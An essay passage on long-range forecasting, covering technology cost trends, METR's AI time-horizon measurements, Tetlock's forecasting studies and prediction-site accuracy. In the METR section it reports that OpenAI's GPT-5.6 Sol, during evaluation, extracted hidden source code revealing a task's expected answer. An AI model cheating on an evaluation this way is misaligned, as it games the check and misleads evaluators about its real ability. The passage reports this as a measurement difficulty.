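Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They picked a past date and used only the five yearly changes before it to forecast the cost in every later year they had data for, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

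The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks are correlated, so that one bad year makes another more likely. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation, and at a value of 0.63 the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every forecast distance. They chose 0.63 because it matched, so this isn't a pure test, although a single value had to fit 20 distances. The average of their estimates for individual technologies was only 0.25.

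Longer records, at least up to 16 years, improved the forecasts about as much as the formula implies, which suggests that the slopes were fairly stable. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the method. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted.

The test was probably easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies would be dropped.

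The data also show that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with shocks of about the same size. For transistors, the drift was −0.50 and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24. Across the 53 technologies, the rate of improvement accounted for 87% of the variation in *K*, the standard deviation of the shocks.

Knowing more about a technology doesn't necessarily improve a forecast much. Wright's law predicts cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one method gave a large error, the other usually did too.

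### An example: solar panels

In 2013, a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15, to forecast the price in 2030, 17 years ahead.

In the central forecast, the logarithm of the price falls by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which multiplies the price by e^−1.7 ≈ 0.18 and gives about $0.15.

The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) = 0.15 × √(17 + 289/33) ≈ 0.76. If the price in 2030 were no lower than in 2013, the forecast would be off by at least 1.7, or 2.2 standard deviations, which has a chance of a little over 1%. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to about 1.03. An error of 1.7 is then 1.65 standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 5%, as Farmer and Lafond report.

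The range within two standard deviations of the central forecast runs from about 2 cents to $1.18, a sixtyfold difference in price even with 33 years of data on a steadily improving technology. But the forecaster can state that range in advance, and thousands of old forecasts suggest that its width is about right.

### A unit for AI

A watt is the same unit whatever kind of panel produces it. Units are a problem for many other technologies. Farmer and Lafond give the example of television sets, which improved so much that the price of "a television" means different things in different decades. AI is a harder case. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has the equal steps of a thermometer, so a claim that one model was a bigger leap than another may reflect the test more than the models.

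METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its metric, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI system attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*. In its simplest form, the curve is

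P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long AI systems take, which is usually much less. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't know the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

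### Two slopes from one series

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, after adding 73 tasks to its suite, removing 15 and revising 53:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
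| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

(The new trend from 2019 uses old scores for the models before 2023.)

The best model in the January release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each of the new trends from there gives:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 19 hours | 254 hours |
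| 130.8 days | 37 hours | 1,770 hours |
| 88.6 days | 93 hours | 28,000 hours |

The fastest and slowest extrapolations differ by a factor of 4.8 after one year and about 110 after three. At three years, AI would complete tasks that take a person six weeks under the slowest extrapolation and 14 years under the fastest.

Farmer and Lafond would advise using the longest record available, provided that the slope has not changed. If it has changed, the older data will bias the estimate. The trend from 2024 avoids that problem but covers only about two years. According to their formula, when a two-year record is used to forecast three years ahead, uncertainty about the slope contributes one and a half times as much squared error as future shocks do.

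There are reasons to think the slope really did change. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which uses chain of thought. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures of ability. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on abilities that are harder to check.

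A forecaster who accepts the new slope still has to decide how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the January release, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer increase that share so quickly.

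The slope could also steepen again. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check it. If the figure is right, AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and a random walk with constant drift doesn't account for that effect.

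Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in tasks. METR's revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which makes a three-year extrapolation about five times larger. It lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity.

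### When the measure runs out

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to estimate the model's time horizon. If a model completes nearly every task, its horizon could be slightly longer than the longest tasks or ten times their length, and the fitted curve would look much the same.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, then raised the figure to account for the recent acceleration. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities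 (again)* (2026).

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both her 20th and 80th percentiles. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Few of the longest tasks had reliable times, because in January METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

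In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median forecast was already above that limit, so even if it was accurate, there might have been no reliable measurement to confirm it.

The series had other problems besides a shortage of long tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and a forecaster in January had no way to know which it would choose. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of philosophical and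 conceptual arguments.

METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarised press coverage of the update. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

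Adding longer tasks extends the range of the measure, but it can also change what is being measured, as the January revision did. A forecast of "METR's time horizon at the end of 2026" can be scored fairly only if the new number measures roughly the same thing as the old one.

Benchmarks with a maximum score stop measuring progress more abruptly. In 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described how AI systems learn to get nearly everything right soon after researchers introduce a benchmark, at which point it is "saturated". Someone then writes a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. A question about the top score on a saturated benchmark would still resolve, but it wouldn't distinguish someone who expected steady progress from someone who expected an explosion, because both would have answered "nearly 100%".

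The same essay pointed out that nobody could yet forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027, because nobody had written benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

### From the series to the work

A forecaster can also extend a series correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. People care about METR's horizon mostly because of what it suggests about real work, such as AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. He calculated that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations gave task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

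Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. Naam also adjusted his OpenAI figure for vague or impossible requests, and the gap would be larger without that adjustment.

The company data still show rapid progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. But success varied widely between kinds of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

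### What no series contains

Farmer and Lafond's records all begin after someone had invented the technology and started selling it. Their results are useful for forecasting the price of solar panels, but not for forecasting when the next invention of that kind will appear. Someone in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores might have forecast the scores for 2015. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* points out that the same chart contained no sign that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

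Two philosophers have argued that this limit is a matter of logic. Karl Popper gave his version in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to find laws of historical development:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

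The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper defended this premise by arguing that we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. If a scientist could work out next year's discovery now, the discovery would already have been made. Popper thought this applied to any predictor, including a calculating machine or a society of scientists, because none can obtain its own future results ahead of time.

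In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept. He imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it himself.

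Both arguments seem right about the content of a discovery, but a forecast can leave that content out. The solar forecast for 2030 depends on manufacturing improvements that engineers had not yet made in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond didn't need to know what those improvements would be. So the second premise is too strong if it covers how fast knowledge grows or how it affects prices. Popper allowed for some of this. He said his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions.

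The wheel is also an unusual invention, because a good description of it is nearly enough to build one. People described flying machines for centuries before anyone flew in an aeroplane. Kokotajlo could write about AI agents in 2021 because the concept already existed, as did the concept of the intelligence explosion before *AI 2027*. MacIntyre's argument doesn't count against forecasts of either, but it does mean that a scenario can include only the transitions its author can describe. If a radically new idea matters to AI in the 2030s, it will be missing from every scenario written before someone thinks of it.

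Forecasters can estimate the chance of a discovery by a given date without knowing what it will be. Suppose a field has changed its basic design four times in 20 years, at random intervals. That is 0.2 changes a year, so the chance of at least one more in the next five years is 1 − e^−1, or about 63%. To calculate the base rate, forecasters would have to agree on which past changes to count. To score the forecast, they would also need a rule for recognising the next change, which is hard to write for a design that nobody has thought of.

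Questions about what a technology does are easier to write than questions about how it works. METR's series runs from GPT-2, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2019, to the agents of 2026, so it covers three of the transitions in Kokotajlo's account. Someone who had never heard of reasoning models could have used the early part of the series to forecast the length of tasks that AI would complete in 2025. The forecast would probably have been too low, because the slope steepened around when those models arrived.

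## Tournaments and forecasting sites: accuracy at different times to resolution

Where no measured series exists, forecasters rely on judgement. Evidence on how far ahead judgement works comes from studies and websites where people gave probabilities for precise questions and then waited for the answers, though few waited long. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a study of many varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead, without the usual faults of vague wording, missing probabilities and missing baselines, but found none. He thought two projects led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest, although neither focused on long-range forecasts.

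### Expert Political Judgment

In the earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists on countries inside and outside their own fields. For example, he asked whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, and whether the majority party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later. Each question had a fixed list of answers, so Tetlock knew how often random guessing would be right, which was one time in three for these examples.

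Most of Tetlock's questions looked 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had resolved, and none of the 25-year ones. He therefore compared forecasts for the next year or two with forecasts that mostly covered three to five years. The longer ones were less accurate, and people sometimes cite this as evidence that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller difference than that claim had led him to expect.

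Tetlock had said there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out beyond the obvious. Readers could easily mistake this statement about missing evidence for a finding that such forecasts fail. Almost two decades after the book was published, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues pointed out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book had presented no data bearing directly on whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years. The book did show that accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, period and subject, and that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields even at short range.

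### Why accuracy rises as the end date nears

Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, reported to IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Most of its forecasts were for one to six months ahead, so they provide little evidence about accuracy over decades. But participants could forecast the same question at different times, and an unpublished project report plotted accuracy against the number of days left until the question closed.

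The chart measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. In the five-question example used earlier to explain the Brier score, the events that happened had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the others had 0.7 and 0.2. The forecaster ordered five of the six pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC measures only discrimination, so a forecaster could halve every probability and ruin her calibration without changing her AUC.

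*How feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's article, reproduces his description of the chart. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. "Superforecasters", the project's most accurate participants, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before questions closed, both groups were almost always right. Muehlhauser thought the results were at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

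Accuracy rises towards the end date partly because of how people word questions. One reader in the discussion recalled that some of the project's questions had the form "Will this happen by that date?", and explained the effect with earthquakes. Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake in the coming year, spread evenly over the months. A forecaster who knows this says 50% at the start. After 11 months, she says 100% if an earthquake has struck and about 6% if none has. Her expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to about 0.03 because most of the year has already passed, even though she is no better at predicting earthquakes in the next month than in any later one.

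A chart like this can't establish a general limit on foresight. Another reader, who had traded in prediction markets, argued that its slope depends more on which questions were in the tournament than on how predictable the future is. A different set of questions could have produced a flat line at any level of accuracy.

### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Expert Political Judgment also included a few questions that looked much further ahead, though Tetlock had little hope of finding any skill in the answers. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored these forecasts after 2022, when the last of the 25-year ones came due.

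Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions of intermediate difficulty. Asking people in 1997 to name the US president of 2022 would have favoured sceptics, since nobody could have been expected to know. Everyone would have looked skilled if the questions were mostly about countries like Iceland, which was obviously less likely than Pakistan to test a nuclear bomb. They chose slow changes that have known causes and occur in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. A structural engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. They hoped that a specialist might do something similar for a country with a weapons programme and a hostile neighbour.

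Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes or secession. Three countries on the list later became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years, so five of the 42 questions had positive outcomes. Borders changed in nine of 40 cases, including Sudan's and Ukraine's.

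The original paper gave Brier scores. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues added the AUC figures in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three experts who had commented on the paper. They use "meliorism" to mean the view that some long-range forecasting is possible.

| Subject | Forecasts from | Brier, 5 years | Brier, 10 years | Brier, 25 years | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
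| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Nuclear weapons | Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borders | Both groups | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders | Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The base-rate rows give every country the share of cases in which the event really happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

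The subject mattered more than the number of years ahead. Generalists had a higher AUC on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead (0.89) than either group had on borders five years ahead (0.86). Specialists' AUC on nuclear weapons hardly fell with longer horizons.

The Brier scores get worse with time in every row, but some of this is due to the base rate. More borders change in 25 years than in five, which brings the outcomes closer to an even split and raises the uncertainty term. Comparing each score with the base-rate forecast allows for that. On borders, forecasters improved on the base rate by about a third at five years and by about an eighth at 25, so there was a real loss of skill. Specialists on nuclear weapons improved on it by about two-thirds at ten years and half at 25. (These fractions are rough, because the published scores have only two decimal places.)

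Specialists did better on nuclear weapons mainly by separating the likely countries from the unlikely ones. Their 25-year forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea averaged 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% for generalists. They gave Saudi Arabia 6% and Taiwan 1%, while generalists gave 14% and 7%. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away; North Korea tested one nine years later. Specialists also gave Iran 52%, but Iran still had no declared weapon in 2022.

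Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. According to Tetlock and colleagues, a commentator on their work, Treisman, attributed the difference to "causal regularity". A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them, whereas borders change for many reasons that vary from case to case. Treisman also said that the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes democratic is easier to forecast over the long range than the short. If he is right, the difficulty of a forecast depends less on how many years ahead it looks than on whether the same causes will still be at work when it comes due.

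### How much the 25-year results can bear

Tetlock and colleagues calculate that someone who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation and raised false alarms in 4% of other cases. These figures are less solid than they look, because only one country on the lists became a declared nuclear power within five years of a forecast, and that was Pakistan after 1997. Eleven specialists had given a forecast for Pakistan, so the 82% presumably means that nine of them were right.

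The 25-year AUC depends on three countries. In its statistical tests, the original paper treats the nuclear forecasts as 126 separate questions, counting each country once for each time horizon and again if it was on the list in both years. These questions are not independent, because anyone who understood Pakistan's position in 1997 would have done well on it at 5, 10 and 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Participants had to choose from 11 probabilities in steps of 0.1, so someone who thought a risk was 4% had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65% of answers. The period was also fairly calm. The researchers concede that they made skill easier to find by posing easy questions about slow-moving subjects. They present the result as a proof of concept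 that long-range skill can exist, which doesn't show how common it is.

They also calculated how the scores would have changed had history gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons after 2008, specialists' advantage over generalists would have been slightly larger. If Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired them, both groups' scores would have been much worse, and the gap between them would have narrowed from 0.03 to 0.02.

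One error specific to long periods is raising a probability too little as the period lengthens. If a country has a steady 10% chance of going nuclear in any five years, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, but those who started at 10% or more mostly raised them by less than this formula implies, as though they had anchored on their first answer. The formula assumes a constant risk, so some may have had good reasons to depart from it. Specialists in proliferation came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate.

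### Two websites with opposite results

Forecasting websites have far more data than Tetlock's study, but over shorter periods. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people on PredictionBook, a hobbyist site that opened in 2008. About three-quarters of the forecasts resolved within a year.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
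|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The longest-range forecasts scored best. People who had made more than 100 forecasts on the site did much better than those who had made only one, with average scores of 0.153 and 0.245 respectively. But Rethink Priorities found a similar mix of new and experienced forecasters at every range, so experience can't explain the pattern.

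The last column, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), helps explain the improvement because it falls as people give more extreme probabilities. It falls by 0.020 between the top and bottom rows, while the actual score falls by 0.022, so nearly all of the improvement goes with more extreme probabilities. People were more confident about the longer questions, mostly that something would not happen, and their confidence was about as well founded as on the shorter ones. That would make sense if the longer questions were easier.

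Metaculus forecasts showed the opposite pattern. They were slightly more accurate closer to resolution, as most people would expect. Rethink Priorities examined the site's community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions. The average Brier score was 0.151 when a question was less than a year from resolution, and about 0.168 when it was further away.

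The two calculations differed in how much their long-range and short-range groups of questions overlapped. A Metaculus question that stayed open for three years counted as long-range at first and short-range later, so every long-range question could also appear in the short-range group. On PredictionBook, few people updated their forecasts, and the two groups consisted largely of different questions.

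### Between questions and within them

Simpson's paradox is a pattern that holds within every group but disappears or reverses when someone combines the groups. Imagine a site with easy questions and hard ones, on which forecasters always do worse when they answer earlier:

| Kind of question | Brier score one month ahead | Brier score three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |

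If 80% of the one-month forecasts are about hard questions, their average score is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17. If 80% of the three-year forecasts are about easy questions, their average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.128. The site's three-year forecasts therefore have the better (lower) average, even though its one-month forecasts score better on both hard and easy questions.

Rethink Priorities thought this a very plausible explanation of the PredictionBook scores and pointed to evidence from an earlier analysis of the site. Checking it requires comparing different questions separately from forecasts made at different times on the same question. On PredictionBook, questions that take longer to resolve get better forecasts. But when people forecast the same question at different times, the earlier forecasts are generally worse on both sites.

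To remove differences in difficulty between questions, we can subtract from each forecast's Brier score the average score of all forecasts on that question. In the example, if a hard question had equal numbers of early and late forecasts, their average would be 0.22, so the early ones would get +0.02 and the late ones −0.02. On an easy question, they would get +0.025 and −0.025. With this adjustment, forecasts made further ahead do worse on PredictionBook as well as on Metaculus, though the effect is very small compared with the scatter of the scores.

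Comparing earlier and later forecasts on the same question brings back the earthquake problem. Later forecasters have less time left to predict and already know what happened in the rest of the period, so they would do better even if the near future were no more predictable than the distant one. Comparing different questions has another problem, because questions with different time horizons may also differ in difficulty. Tetlock's 25-year study largely avoids both problems because people answered questions about the same countries for all three periods in one sitting.

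### Events that don't arrive

On Metaculus and PredictionBook, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap was wider for longer-range forecasts. Metaculus's community prediction was very well calibrated within a year of resolution, but further out, events at most probability levels happened less often than forecast. On PredictionBook, both experienced and inexperienced forecasters overestimated how often events would happen on questions more than a year away, and people who had made only a few forecasts did especially badly when they gave an event more than a 60% chance.

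To measure the size of the error, Rethink Priorities fitted a straight line to half of the forecasts made by regular PredictionBook users and tested it on the other half. The corrected probability for a forecast of *p* was 0.94*p* − 0.015 if the forecast resolved in under a year and 0.86*p* − 0.109 if it took more than five years. A 70% forecast would become 64% in the first case and 49% in the second. The long-range correction is only a rough indication, because it turns a 10% forecast into an impossible −2%, and the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated in the test.

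Rethink Priorities suggested that forecasters had neglected base rates. Most PredictionBook questions had the form "Will X happen?", and people who can imagine X happening may be reluctant to put its probability below 10%, particularly when it has years to happen. Such questions usually resolve as no, and by late 2019 only 29% of Metaculus questions had resolved as yes. Answers of 50% were less common at long range, which gives little support to another possible explanation, that people fall back on 50% when they have no idea.

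Some of the gap could come from how the analysis grouped forecasts. Rethink Priorities measured the time from a forecast to its resolution, and a question such as "Will X happen within ten years?" can resolve as yes at any point but as no only at the end. If 100 such events each have a 50% chance of happening within the decade, at a constant rate, about 29 will happen in the first five years, 21 in the next five, and 50 not at all. A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but she would seem to have over-predicted change at long range, because only 21 of the 71 questions that took more than five years to resolve, or 30%, resolved as yes. Questions about a fixed date, such as the price of oil on a certain day, don't have this problem. The share of the observed gap that this explains depends on how many PredictionBook questions were of each kind, which nobody seems to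 have counted.

Tetlock's study is free of this effect too, because every question has an answer at 5, 10 and 25 years whether or not the event came early. The direction of the error depended on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues found that 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation were too high by six percentage points on average, and those of border changes too low by three. Long-range forecasts therefore don't always over-predict change, though doing so may be a common mistake on websites where users write their own questions. Automatically lowering every long-range forecast would have improved the forecasts of nuclear proliferation but worsened those of border changes.

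### Many years, few transitions

These comparisons all vary the number of years, but hardly any vary the number of transitions. When Pakistan tested a nuclear bomb in 1998, it joined other countries in having a technology that had existed since 1945, and border changes are older still. A specialist in 1988 could forecast both using concepts and causes that would still apply in 2013, and Tetlock had picked the subjects partly for that reason. The forecasting sites cover a wider range of topics, but Rethink Priorities sorted their questions by time and by the forecaster's experience, not by how much qualitative change a "yes" would require.

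PredictionBook's results support only limited conclusions about AI. The main events of *AI 2027* fall within three years of its publication, and PredictionBook's users scored no worse at that distance than they did within a year. But probably very few of their questions involved four transitions in a row, as *AI 2027* does, so the scores offer little reassurance about it. The good scores at five years and beyond may even reflect a shortage of such questions, if people chose long-range topics where little was likely to change. The 25-year study gives some support to the idea that a long-range forecast can be fairly easy when the causes stay the same.

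Separating distance in time from distance in transitions would require questions with the same time to resolution but different numbers of transitions. Judges could count the transitions before the answers were known and compare the scores afterwards. The count would involve some opinion, as it does for Kokotajlo's scenarios, but the outcomes could not influence it.

Nuclear war is the nearest thing to a transition in Tetlock's data. In 1997, participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. There had been no case since 1945, so they had almost nothing to calculate a base rate from. Specialists in proliferation put the ten-year risk at 5%, and generalists put it at 13%. No war occurred in the first two periods, and specialists had the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated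 that if a war had broken out before 2007, specialists would have scored 0.85 and generalists 0.73. The specialists, who had the best record on individual countries, would then have done worse on the event that mattered most. The two groups nearly agreed on the 100-year risk, at 40% and 42%, and those forecasts resolve in 2097.

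## Technology forecasts checked decades later

Old technology forecasts seem more useful for studying transitions than questions about borders and elections. In the 1960s and 1970s, people published hundreds of forecasts about machines that did not exist yet, and most of their dates have passed. Muehlhauser searched for a sound study of long-range forecasting and found none. He also looked at old forecasts themselves, and his examples show why it is hard to learn much from them.

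### What goes wrong between forecasting and marking

One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that "wide access" could mean access for thousands, millions or billions of people. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in a different decade under each reading.

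This vagueness comes largely from novelty. A forecaster in 1964 might have pictured a single large archive with an obvious date of public access, but the technology arrived as a network of many archives with no single opening day. Naming a number of users would have helped, but the forecaster would still have had to define "facility" and "central." Another 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess.

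Some forecasts were vague even though their subject was familiar. A 1983 forecast said that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000. The forecaster could have given a percentage. Forecasts of familiar quantities were often precise, though. In 1972, for example, someone predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

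Over time, the figures needed to check a forecast can also go missing, even when the forecast isn't about a new technology. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers later found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins (2018) had to score predictions about Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and gross national product, a measure that fell out of use in the 1990s.

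Long waits probably weaken incentives too. Muehlhauser found that many forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for checking the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever checked them. Some forecasters also have aims other than accuracy. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate.

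Neither time nor novelty explains why so few forecasters stated their confidence. They could have written "70%" in 1964 as easily as today.

The baselines are missing partly because the technologies were new. A researcher can still extend the census figures available in 1967 and see how well they would have predicted the US population in 2000. For a machine that nobody had built, there may be no figures to extend. The alternative is to compare the forecast with those of other informed people, but those had to be collected at the time.

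### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list after the date had passed.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored 100 forecasts. Eight experts from various scientific fields independently rated each one on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 a prediction that might still come true, a 4 a wrong prediction, and a 5 one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating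 was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. Forecasts in every other field, including materials, defence, aerospace and biotechnology, were correct much less often.

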